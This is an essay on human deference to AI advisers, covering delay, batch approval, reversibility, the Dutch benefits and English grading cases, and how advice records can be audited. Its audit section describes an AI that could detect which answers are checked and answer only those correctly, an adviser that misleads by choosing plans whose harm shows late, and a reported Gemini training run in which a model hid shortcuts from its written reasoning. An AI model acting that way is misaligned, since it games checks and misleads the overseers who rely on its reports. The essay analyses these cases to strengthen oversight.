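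*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a much larger field study, found that people gave slow answers no such credit. It examined 324,029 conversations on a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. Answers slowed by congestion did no better in the votes. Each doubling of the wait also lowered the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points. The effect is small, but a follow-up question is one of the easiest ways to check advice. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Efendić and others, in which people relied less on predictions that an algorithm had produced slowly. That would lower the follow rate without improving anyone's judgement, because a slow prediction may still be good.

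Waiting alone probably does little to improve judgement. Hurry can make people more deferential, so it is worth avoiding, but participants in Swaroop and colleagues' study still followed 41% of the inferior advice with no timer. How people use the wait seems to matter more than its length. Even making them commit to an answer first is not reliable, since it did not protect participants in the heart-sound study.

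### When people approve in bulk

A system can require a person to approve every action and still leave almost no delay between advice and action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that reviewers need usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome, and that without these, approval becomes largely a formality. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats human approval of each step as impossible once AI agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends that people make decisions at chosen points instead, and lists batch review as one form of this oversight.

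A manager who approves all 10,000 recommendations in an hour has about a third of a second for each, which is too little time to judge them, and all 200 errors go through before the first complaint arrives. If the manager instead released 500 a day without reading any of them, and somebody noticed the fault after two days, 20 errors would go through. The manager's review catches nothing in either case. Fewer errors go through only because the batches are smaller, so an organisation that wants this protection would do better to limit batch size than to urge the manager to read more carefully.

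Deference may also speed up the work. Swaroop and colleagues found that participants who followed more bad advice answered faster on average. If staff in the running example stopped reading and handled 2,000 cases a day instead of 500, two days would produce 80 wrong acts instead of 16. The follow rate would rise by only a quarter, from 80% to 100%, but the pace would quadruple. An advice-only arrangement doesn't limit staff to 500 cases a day, and their employer will often prefer 2,000.

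### Maven and the school in Minab

The most serious recent example is the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The US military used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines data from many sources and helps identify targets for commanders. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of automation bias among military cadets and the public, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

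That is one target every 86 seconds. Each target may have received more attention than that, because many people may have worked in parallel and officers may have examined some targets long before the war. With 50 people reviewing different targets at the same time, for example, each target could have had over an hour. The public figures do not show how much review each target received.

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of them were children, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a newsletter article summarising a Bloomberg investigation. The newsletter's headline overstates the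 findings, because Bloomberg's sources, officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, listed overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and staffing cuts.

Palantir denies that its software was responsible and says there is no evidence that it was, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

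Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Neither account comes from published findings. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers wanted the Pentagon to release the results of its inquiry. The Pentagon had not done so by 26 November. The public record does not show how long anyone examined the target, whether they had reason to doubt it, or whether the strike would have gone ahead without Maven.

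If the reported causes are right, more time might have helped even without making an officer think harder, because the military could have obtained newer imagery. Investigators also found that somebody had missed an analyst's remark and that US intelligence systems were not connected to one another, according to a news report quoted in *Analyst's Missed Remark Surfaced in Iran School Strike Probe* (LampLighter, 2026). A day's delay would have given such information time to reach the people choosing targets, but if the systems could not pass it on, a week might have made no difference. As with the deleted database, noticing the fault after the strike could protect only later targets.

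### When waiting does the harm

Failing to act soon enough can also be dangerous. Manufacturers sell two kinds of defibrillator, a device that restarts a normal heartbeat with an electric shock. A semi-automatic model analyses the heart's rhythm and tells a bystander to press a button, while a fully automatic one gives the shock itself after a warning. The American Heart Association's 2005 guidelines estimate that survival falls by 7% to 10% for every minute without a shock if nobody performs CPR. The bystander is useful because they can see whether anyone is touching the patient. But hesitating lowers the patient's chance of survival, and thinking for longer won't give the bystander a better reading of the heart's rhythm.

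Emergency doctors face a milder version of the problem because they need to be both quick and right. Under time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues' participants took 41 seconds per puzzle when the advice came first and 55 seconds when they had to answer before seeing it, with no significant difference in overall accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, making people answer first raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70% among those most prone to follow bad advice. A hospital might reasonably save the slower procedure for difficult cases.

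Defence against cyberattack can leave even less time to act on advice. Moore and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that when the worm struck in January 2003, the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. It reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. A defender who spent two minutes considering whether to block the traffic would have allowed about 14 doublings, enough to turn one infected machine into some 16,000. An AI that only advises would be nearly useless against an attack this fast, although software that blocks traffic without human approval will sometimes block the wrong traffic.

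Most work is less urgent, and the harm from delay is easier to overlook because it comes from acting late on good advice. In the running example, the slow pace and the staff's judgement together prevent 184 wrong acts, which saves $1.84 million at the invented cost of $10,000 each used earlier. But at 500 cases a day, the average case waits about ten working days, so the 10,000 cases wait about 100,000 working days in total. Even if staff fix the fault and resume work at once, the delay costs more than it saves if each day's wait costs more than about $18 per case. A day's delay may cost less than that for a reply to a routine enquiry, but it would cost far more for a suspected cancer referral.

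## The chance to reverse course

Delay helps only if somebody changes course before the harm is complete. People who carry out a plan usually get several chances to do that, because they have to divide the work into steps. Suppose an AI advises a clinic to move its patient records to a new supplier. A director signs the contract, a technician copies the records, the receptionists learn the new screens, and some weeks later a manager cancels the old system. These people act on different days, and some need a signature or a budget first. An AI that could act on its own and had the right passwords could do most of this overnight.

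An AI that acts continues with its plan until somebody intervenes, but a plan carried out by people stops when they stop working on it. The new screens may confuse them, the technician may fall ill, or the money may run out. These interruptions can happen even if nobody doubts the AI's advice, so the steps have some value even when people defer completely. The steps are much more valuable if people look at the results of each one before taking the next. People can't stop partway through a plan that consists of a single act, like the command that deleted Lemkin's database.

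### Undoing, stopping and leaving

Reversing course can mean undoing an act, stopping a plan halfway or no longer using the adviser. A shop can undo a wrong charge with a refund, and a technician can restore deleted records from a backup. Whether people can undo an act depends mostly on the act itself, so limiting an AI to advice does little to make acts reversible. A refund works just as well if an AI made the charge itself, and nobody can undo the missile strike on the school in Minab, whoever chose the target.

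Stopping halfway prevents the rest of the harm but leaves the harm already done. In the running example, staff carry out 160 wrong recommendations a month, at a cost of $10,000 each. Suppose each one takes four steps that do equal harm, and in half of the cases the fault becomes obvious after the second step. Stopping there would save $5,000 in each of 80 cases, or $400,000 a month. The benefit depends on how many of the steps are safe places to stop, because some plans do more harm half finished than complete. A clinic with its records split between two systems may be more dangerous than one with all of them in the worse system, and a surgeon can't walk away in the middle of an operation.

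If people stop using an AI adviser, they prevent later errors but don't correct earlier ones. Advice-only deployment has its clearest advantage when people want to stop using the AI, because they are already doing the work themselves. A driver who closes a route planner is still driving the car, whereas an office that disconnects an AI that did the work itself has nobody doing it until people take over. The advantage lasts only as long as people can still do the work without advice.

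### What the option is worth

In the 1970s, economists worked out how much keeping a choice open is worth. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered a piece of wild land that its owner could develop now or later but could never restore. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) restates their argument using two periods. Developing the land brings benefits *D*₁ in the first period and *D*₂ in the second, and preserving it brings *P*₁ and *P*₂. The owner knows all of these except *P*₂, which will be low (below *D*₂) with probability *p* and high (above *D*₂) with probability 1 − *p*.

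An owner who expects to learn nothing more can only compare averages. If development is better on average in the second period, this owner should develop the land now whenever *D*₁ exceeds *P*₁. An owner who will learn the true value of *P*₂ before the second period can do better by waiting, and should develop now only if

*D*₁ − *P*₁ > *a*(1 − *p*)(*H* − *D*₂)

where *H* is the high value of *P*₂ and *a* discounts future benefits to their present value. The right-hand side is the average loss from having developed land that the owner later wants back. Suppose development brings 6 in the second period, while preservation brings 2 with a probability of 80% and 11 with a probability of 20%. Without discounting, the right-hand side is 0.2 × (11 − 6) = 1. Preservation is worth only 3.8 on average in the second period, well below 6. The owner should still wait, unless developing now brings more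 than 1 extra in the first period.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion while studying whether to run a ring road around Paris through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) extends the idea to firms, which usually can't recover what they invest but can often wait for news about prices and costs. Later economists found that the effect can fail when people choose how much to invest and the benefits don't rise in proportion to the amount.

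An AI that ranks plans by their average outcome, as if no decision could be postponed, would repeat the mistake of Henry's planners. It would recommend too many irreversible acts, and people who defer to it would carry them out. They would find this error hard to spot, because every average in the AI's calculation might be right.

Graham-Tomasi also points out that the prospect of learning should not affect a decision if it will be impossible to find out later that the decision was wrong. This limit matters a great deal for deference because people who defer may well receive that information and not act on it, in which case it helps them no more than if they had never received it.

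An invented example shows how much people lose by ignoring warnings. An AI recommends a plan that gains 10 if it is right and loses 100 if it is wrong, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong. Carrying out the plan at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average. Running a trial first subtracts 1 from the total, but it exposes a wrong plan half the time and never gives a false alarm. If people stop whenever they get a warning, they carry out a wrong plan only 5% of the time, and the average value rises to 9 − 5 − 1 = 3. If the adviser persuades them to ignore half of the warnings, they carry out a wrong plan 7.5% of the time, and the average value is 9 − 7.5 − 1 = 0.5. If they ignore a share *s* of the warnings, the average value is 3 − 5*s*.

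| What people do | Chance of carrying out a wrong plan | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead without a trial | 10% | −1 |
| Run the trial and heed every warning | 5% | +3 |
| Ignore half of the warnings | 7.5% | +0.5 |
| Ignore 60% of the warnings | 8% | 0 |
| Ignore 80% of the warnings | 9% | −1 |
| Ignore every warning | 10% | −2 |

Moderate deference therefore reduces the benefit of the trial but doesn't eliminate it. At 80% deference, the trial is worth no more than going ahead at once, and above that it is worth less, because people go through the trial but don't use its warnings. This is worrying because the running example also has a follow rate of 80%.

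How often people follow wrong advice is only a rough guide to how often they would ignore a trial's warnings. Most people in the experiments on wrong advice had only their own reasoning to set against the AI's. A trial produces evidence, such as patients who get worse or customers who complain, which should be harder to ignore than a private doubt. But the heart-sound study suggests that people might not notice a warning at all unless it is very obvious. If people ignored warnings as often as Shaw and Nave's participants with payment and feedback followed wrong advice (57.7%), the plan with its trial would be worth about 0.1, barely better than rejecting the plan.

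The other assumptions are also generous. If abandoning a wrong plan after the trial meant a loss of 30 rather than none, the value when people heeded every warning would fall from 3 to 1.5. If instead the trial gave a false alarm for one right plan in ten, and people stopped each time, the value would fall from 3 to 2.1.

In the example, the adviser causes harm between the warning and the decision to stop. People could protect themselves by agreeing before the trial what result will end the plan, and by not asking the adviser whether a bad result counts. A hospital might decide in advance to withdraw a new dosing scheme after three bad reactions. Its staff could still break the rule, but they would have to do so openly, which is harder than accepting a plausible explanation for each reaction as it comes.

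### Preferring questions with reversible answers

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom apply similar caution earlier, when people choose what to ask. They advise people who consult an oracle to prefer questions whose solutions can be reversed. For example, a city might ask an AI for new traffic-light timings, which an engineer can change back in an afternoon, before asking where to build a bridge.

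People who follow every recommendation an AI gives will still make fewer permanent mistakes if they ask it only about decisions they can reverse. This rule suits them unusually well because it doesn't require them to tell good advice from bad. They apply it when they choose the question, before there is any answer to defer to.

The rule excludes many of the most valuable questions, because they are about irreversible acts. A patient with a burst appendix needs surgery, and refusing to ask about surgery would be more dangerous. People can also be wrong about what they can reverse. A new dose may seem easy to change until it damages the patient's kidneys, and if the doctor asks the same AI whether the change is reversible, the doctor is deferring to it again. Somebody also has to find the error, perhaps from a record of past advice, while there is still time to act on it. An adviser that misled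 on purpose could choose plans whose harm appears late.

### Why Dutch parents waited years

The Dutch childcare benefits affair suggests that wrong decisions about welfare payments are not easy to reverse, even though money is one of the easiest things to give back. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the Dutch tax authorities adopted a "risk classification model" in 2013 to score applications for the benefit. The model compared each application with past ones that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and the score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authorities approved low-risk applications automatically. Civil servants reviewed those with the highest scores and could label the applicant a fraudster, but the system gave them no reason for the score.

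The model's role here was only partly advisory. A person decided whether to apply the fraud label, but the authorities suspended payments as soon as the model selected a family. Officials could then demand back everything the family had received if a single signature was missing, and the total could easily reach tens of thousands of euros. Families with the fraud label who owed more than €3,000 also lost the right to repay in instalments, without anyone checking whether they had meant to cheat.

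Amnesty International blames the model for only part of the affair. Harsh rules and rigid readings of the law also contributed, as did pressure on the tax authorities to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of their new methods. Officials also pursued some families, independently of any risk score, through investigations of childcare agencies. The follow rate can't be estimated precisely from this case because we don't know how often civil servants rejected the model's fraud flags. But the case shows how slowly an institution can correct itself, even when the people harmed are complaining and the action involves only money.

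Warnings came early enough to help. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation. That year, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authorities, also reported that their conduct was unlawful, but the policy did not change. Journalists publicised the affair in September 2018. Parents who went to court got little help, because the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the demands for full repayment until October 2019. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

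Repayment took longer still. By the end of 2025, officials had finished assessing more than 69,000 applications for redress, according to a letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. By then the government had paid over €1.7 billion in compensation, according to answers published by the upper house, the Eerste Kamer (2026). Affected parents received about €40,400 on average, and about 60% received the €30,000 minimum. In July 2026, 13 years after the model's introduction, the Ministerie van Financiën described the operation as still moving towards completion in its *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The ministry also acknowledged questions about whether some parents had received too much.

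The payments could not undo all the harm. Some families lost their homes, went bankrupt or broke up while they waited. Suspending a benefit is almost completely reversible in the first month, when the family may have borrowed from a relative. By the third year, it may have caused an eviction and a divorce, which a refund cannot reverse. An organisation that classes an act as reversible should therefore say how long it will remain so.

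### Why English students waited four days

England's exam grades of 2020 went wrong on a similar scale, and the government reversed them within a week. Ministers had cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Teachers proposed a grade for each student, and Ofqual, the exam regulator, used a statistical formula to adjust the grades to fit each school's past results. Students received their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. The formula had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades. Students and politicians from the governing party protested. On 17 August, Ofqual and the government announced that students would get their teachers' grades, or the formula's if those were higher.

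The formula was much simpler than a modern AI, and nobody reviewed its grades one at a time, so people deferred to it almost completely. The quick reversal did not come from officials catching individual errors. It was also imperfect, because some students had already lost their university places, and universities had to find room for them or ask them to wait a year. The correction also introduced a new inaccuracy, as more than a third of A-level entries ended up with one of the top two grades, compared with about a quarter the year before.

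The victims in England were much easier to see. Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning and could compare them with the predictions on their university applications. Dutch parents received their letters separately over several years. When they asked what they had done wrong, the authorities often refused to say. Many people also tended to disbelieve them because the state had called them fraudsters.

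In both countries, the pressure that worked came through newspapers and politics rather than formal appeals. Two days after the results, Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, but it withdrew them within hours, and the reversal came before any such process could have worked. The Dutch parents could appeal, but for years judges supported the tax authorities. An appeal is useful only if the person who hears it can examine the basis for the original decision. A judge or manager who defers to the same system does little more than approve the decision again.

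English officials could also admit the mistake more easily. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, could apologise for a formula that had been in use for a few days. Dutch officials would have had to admit that the state had falsely accused thousands of families, and to return money that the tax authorities had treated as proof of success. Each month of delay made the admission harder, which gave officials another reason to delay.

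The biggest difference was probably that the teachers' grades were already on file, so Ofqual could replace one set of grades with another. The Dutch authorities had no ready list of what each family should have received, so they had to work through the applications for redress individually. The two cases differ in too many ways to be sure which difference mattered most. Still, an organisation that expects its staff to defer to an AI could copy the English arrangement by recording what it would have done without it. Someone would have to make those decisions, which would use up some of the labour the AI was meant to save. It might be worth doing for a sample of cases, or for those where a mistake would do the most harm.

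Governments can correct past decisions and still rely on such systems. Amnesty International (2026) describes risk profiling in Danish benefit-fraud investigations, French residence permits and Dutch fraud detection, and reports that governments are increasingly automating this profiling.

### When reversible steps add up

The strongest objection to relying on reversal is that many small steps, each easy to take back, can add up to a dependence that nobody can escape. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that society could suffer an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence without any AI seizing power. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less visibly, because these systems need people's labour and thought. A government that depends on taxes from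 its workers, for example, has to keep them educated and reasonably content. As AI replaces people, these systems need them less, and people who have lost economic influence find it harder to regain it through politics.

Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still formally make the decisions but increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. Officials who wanted to review the AI's decisions might need more AI to do so. A politician could reject any single piece of advice, but a parliament whose members could no longer understand their own laws without AI would have trouble rejecting all of it.

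Henry's result helps explain how people could get into this position without choosing it. Suppose an office saves $100,000 a year by relying on an AI adviser, but each year of reliance adds $300,000 to the cost of going back, because experienced staff leave and nobody trains replacements. After one year, the office would go back if it discovered a problem costing more than $300,000. After ten years, it would put up with any problem costing less than $3 million. A manager who compares each year's saving only with that year's risk may renew every time. Over ten small decisions, the manager leaves out the cost of going back, as Henry's planners did. That cost may even start rising before the AI arrives, since Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon make redundant.

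The objection is weaker against AI that only advises than against AI that acts. Much of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* depends on machines replacing human labour, but when AI only advises, people still do the work. Clerks who follow an AI's recommendations still earn wages, pay taxes and know how to send a payment. Soldiers who receive their targets from an AI can still refuse an order. By the paper's reasoning, a state that needs these people still has some reason to treat them well. Deferring to AI may weaken their judgement, as the evidence on lost skills suggests, but an organisation can switch policies more easily if its staff can still carry them out.

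It is less certain that the arrangement would survive. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to rivals that don't.

One reply is that people who keep formal control and have honest advisers can still change course. Shareholders can replace a board, and legislators can repeal a law. People in control also have a selfish reason to ask whether a proposed arrangement would leave them powerless, and an honest adviser would tell them if it would. Deference would help here, because a board that does most of what its AI recommends would probably also follow a recommendation to keep more decisions for itself.

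The reply works best for an organisation under little competitive pressure. Suppose one of two rival companies takes a week over each important decision so that its directors can understand it, while the other lets an AI decide in seconds. If the slower company loses its customers, its directors will still have full control of it, but that control will matter little. An honest adviser could predict this but couldn't solve the problem for one company alone. Both companies would have to agree to slow down, or a regulator would have to make them. But competition is rarely this severe. Slow and fast firms coexist in many industries, and the faster company's owners also want to stay in charge of their profits.

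The chance to reverse course also depends on the speed of AI progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. A pause of several years would give people time to notice what they had lost and to train replacements, though there is little sign of one so far.

An organisation can check how much it depends on its AI adviser before that argument is settled. It could switch off the adviser for one week each year and measure how much of the normal work its staff complete, and how well. If they complete 90% in the first year and 50% in the fourth, giving up the adviser is becoming harder, and managers can weigh that decline against the annual saving.

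## The record of what was advised

People can stop or undo a harmful plan only if somebody finds out that the advice behind it was wrong. Staff who defer to an AI are unlikely to find this out themselves, but if their organisation keeps a record of the advice, somebody else can review it later, find the errors and stop the AI repeating them. This can prevent further harm, although it comes too late for the first people affected.

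### What a useful record contains

An auditor needs to know what information the AI had, what it advised, what people did and how it turned out, so a record of the advice alone is of little use. The table shows a fictional entry from an insurance company's record.

| Part of the record | Example | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should we pay this claim for a flooded kitchen? | A badly worded question can cause a wrong answer |
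| Information supplied | The claim form and two photographs | The AI may have lacked a document that would have changed its advice |
| Advice | Refuse | The auditor compares it with the right answer |
| Stated reasons | The damage is older than the policy | The auditor can check whether this is true |
| Person | The claims handler | The auditor can ask the handler what happened |
| Time | Advice at 10:02, refusal at 10:03 | A short gap suggests that nobody checked |
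| Act | The handler refused the claim | The handler might have rejected the advice |
| Outcome | An engineer dated the damage to last month's flood, and the company paid on appeal | Without it, this refusal looks like any other |

An advice-only deployment records the advice and the act separately, so an organisation can measure its own follow rate. When an AI acts on its own, the log can't show how often a person would have stopped it. If an auditor checks 1,000 advice-only cases, finds wrong advice in 20 and sees that staff carried it out in 16, the follow rate for wrong advice is about 80%. Twenty cases are too few for a precise figure, so the true rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

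A manager who knows the AI's rough error rate can also use the record to detect extreme deference before anyone checks individual cases. Suppose staff rejected only ten of the 10,000 recommendations in the running example. About 200 of the 10,000 were wrong, so even if all ten rejections were justified, staff still followed about 190 wrong recommendations, or 95% of them.

### Checking a random sample

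An auditor draws cases at random from the whole record of advice. For each case, a qualified reviewer answers the original question from the original information, without seeing what the AI advised or what the staff did. The auditor then compares the reviewer's answer with the AI's, and a third person settles any disagreement, since the reviewer may be wrong. Finally, the auditor looks for anything the wrong recommendations have in common.

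A small sample is enough to show that some of the advice is wrong. If 2% of it is wrong, the chance that 150 cases drawn from the record are all right is 0.98^150, or about 5%, so an auditor who checks them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. That chance is almost the same whether the record holds 10,000 cases or a million.

An auditor who checks 1,000 randomly chosen pieces of advice and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. If the rate were 0.3%, that many checks would find no errors only about 5% of the time (0.997^1000). As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after finding no errors is three divided by the number of checks.

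Measuring the error rate takes far more work than finding an error. An auditor who finds three errors in 150 cases can say only that the rate is probably between 0.4% and 5.7%. If only one recommendation in 10,000 would cause a disaster, the auditor must check about 30,000 recommendations for a 95% chance of finding one, and the disaster may well happen before then.

None of these calculations depends on the follow rate. The auditor need not be the person who deferred, so the audit finds errors just as well when staff follow every recommendation, and it prevents more harm. Suppose the 200 wrong recommendations in the running example have a common cause, staff handle 500 cases a day, and an auditor checks ten of those each day. The auditor will find the first error after about five and a half days on average. If that is enough to identify the fault and stop it, staff who follow 80% of wrong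 advice will have made about 44 wrong decisions instead of 160, so the audit prevents 116. Staff who follow all of it will have made about 55 instead of 200, so the audit prevents 145.

But an audit is much less likely to find errors if the auditor also defers to the AI. An auditor who reads the AI's advice first and catches only 20% of the errors has a 45% chance of finding at least one in 150 cases, compared with 95% for an auditor who catches them all. The auditor therefore has to answer each question without seeing the advice. This is slow, but an organisation that could never spend half an hour on each of 10,000 cases can do so for 150.

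A random sample can also miss a fault that affects only a small group. If the AI is always wrong about one kind of claim that makes up 0.5% of the total, 150 random checks have a 47% chance of missing it. An auditor can sample such a group separately, but only if they think to check it.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom write that when people check an oracle's answers at random, the AI must not be able to tell which answers they will check. Otherwise it could answer those correctly and give any answers to the rest, and a clean audit would be evidence only about the checked answers. Volkswagen similarly sold diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted.

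The simplest precaution is to draw the sample after the AI has given its advice, using a method nobody can predict. The staff shouldn't know which cases will be sampled, or they may take more care over those and make the follow rate look lower than it is. Secrecy is harder when people can check the answers to only some questions, because an AI might learn to recognise those questions by their subject, even if the draw is random.

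### A fault in the scores of American patients

The best-documented example of records exposing a systematic fault comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers offer patients with complicated needs programmes of extra care, with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so many organisations use software to predict who needs them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. According to industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year.

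The software's role was partly advisory. At the large academic hospital the researchers studied, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. For each remaining patient above the 55th percentile, the hospital gave the patient's doctor some background information and asked the doctor to consider enrolling the patient.

The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, along with the data used to calculate the scores. They linked each score to the patient's later diagnoses, laboratory results and medical bills. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, while White patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the threshold. When the researchers simulated a fair selection by replacing healthier White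 patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill, that share rose to 46.5%.

The cause was that the software predicted what a patient's care would cost, as a substitute for how much care the patient needed. American health care spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The score did predict cost accurately. At the median score, care cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. An auditor who compared the predictions with the bills would have found almost nothing wrong, so the record was useful only because it also included data on patients' health.

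Doctors did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same score would have made this 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors made up for a small part of the bias, but by their own statistical test the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be chance. Administrative rules also affected who joined, so these figures don't measure how often doctors followed the advice.

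Even a careful doctor could have missed this, because a doctor sees one patient and one score at a time, and no single score was obviously wrong. The pattern appeared only when somebody compared tens of thousands of scores. Probably the strongest argument for keeping a record is that it can expose errors that an attentive person would miss when reading one recommendation at a time.

Finding the fault took a long time, though. The scores that revealed it dated from 2013 to 2015, and the software was still in use when the paper appeared in October 2019, so the fault had lasted at least four years. It had perhaps lasted much longer, as the paper does not say when it began. Correcting it was much quicker. The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which confirmed them by repeating the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients in that group had 48,772 more chronic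 conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the software to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

### How deference spoils the evidence

An audit works however often people follow the advice, but the rest of the record is less informative when people defer to the AI. A signature beside a recommendation is evidence that a second person considered it and agreed only to the extent that this person would have refused to sign wrong advice.

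If 2% of an AI's advice is wrong, and staff follow 92.7% of the right advice and 79.8% of the wrong advice, as in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, then 1.7% of the advice they approve will be wrong. That is only slightly below the 2% that would be wrong if they approved everything. If they approved only 30% of the wrong advice, the figure would fall to about 0.7%. When an organisation cites 9,000 signatures as proof of its AI's accuracy, those signatures may mostly reflect its staff's deference.

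Rejections are more informative. At the same rates, about 5% of the advice that staff reject is wrong, so an auditor might check more of those cases. But an auditor who looked only at rejections would miss the 160 of the 200 errors that staff approved.

Deference also hides some errors completely, because people see what happens only after the choice they actually make. In an invented example, a bank's AI advises on 1,000 loan applications:

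| AI's advice | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Lend | 570 | 30 |
| Refuse | 100 | 300 |

The AI is wrong about 130 applicants, or 13%. If the staff follow all of its advice, the bank sees 30 defaults and concludes that the AI is wrong 3% of the time. Nothing in the record distinguishes the 100 refused applicants who would have repaid from the 300 who would have defaulted, because none of them got a loan. If developers then train the next version on the loans the bank made, they will have no data that could correct its refusals.

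If staff sometimes lent to applicants the AI had advised rejecting, the bank would have some evidence of how often the AI was wrong. If they lent to 40 of the 400 rejected applicants, chosen at random, about ten would repay, and the bank could estimate that a quarter of the AI's refusals were wrong. Real staff would probably pick the applicants who looked most reliable, so the repayments would make the AI look worse than it was. Even this biased sample would be better than having no repayment data on rejected applicants, as happens when staff always follow the AI.

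The bank could instead choose the 40 by lottery. About 30 of them would default, so with loans of $2,000 each, the experiment would cost up to $60,000. Some organisations could justify that, but a hospital can't withhold surgery by lottery to find out whether its AI was right to recommend the operation. The hospital could ask a second doctor to judge a sample of cases without seeing the advice, but this would provide an opinion rather than an outcome, and the second doctor may make the same mistake as the AI.

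Wrong advice can also look successful. A patient who takes an unnecessary heart drug and stays well will look in the record like someone the drug helped. Obermeyer and colleagues had to consider a related problem, because patients with high scores received extra care. If that care had made them much healthier, correct scores would have looked too high. The researchers ran several tests and ruled out a large effect, but an organisation that only compares advice with results may not think to do this.

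### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

An AI's explanation can save an auditor a lot of time if it is true. Modern systems often write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can search that text for signs of trouble. But the text does not always include what determined the answer.

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* described a training run in which developers had accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). A shortcut here is a way of scoring well without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't work. By the end of the run, the model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions were 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose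 from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. An auditor who searched only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the model's behaviour was getting worse.

The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The penalty does seem to have caused the change, because in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's announcement of the report, gives the episode as an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

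An organisation could repeat the mistake without training a model itself. If its reviewers complain whenever the AI gives an unacceptable reason, and the supplier trains the AI on those complaints, the AI may learn to give acceptable reasons for the same advice. Complaining about the advice instead would be safer.

Auditors can test a stated reason if the record includes the information the AI received. In the insurance example, the AI advised refusal because the damage was older than the policy. An auditor could resubmit the claim with a policy start date earlier than the damage. If the AI still advised refusal, the date probably did not determine its advice, though the AI might have had a second good reason that it left out. The test requires the same version of the software, so the record should also identify the version.

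The reasons people record for their decisions need the same caution. A claims handler who defers to the AI may copy its explanation into the box marked "reason for decision", and a later reader will see two matching explanations that both came from the AI.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). The high-risk category includes much software that only advises, such as programs that assess applicants for jobs, loans or public benefits.

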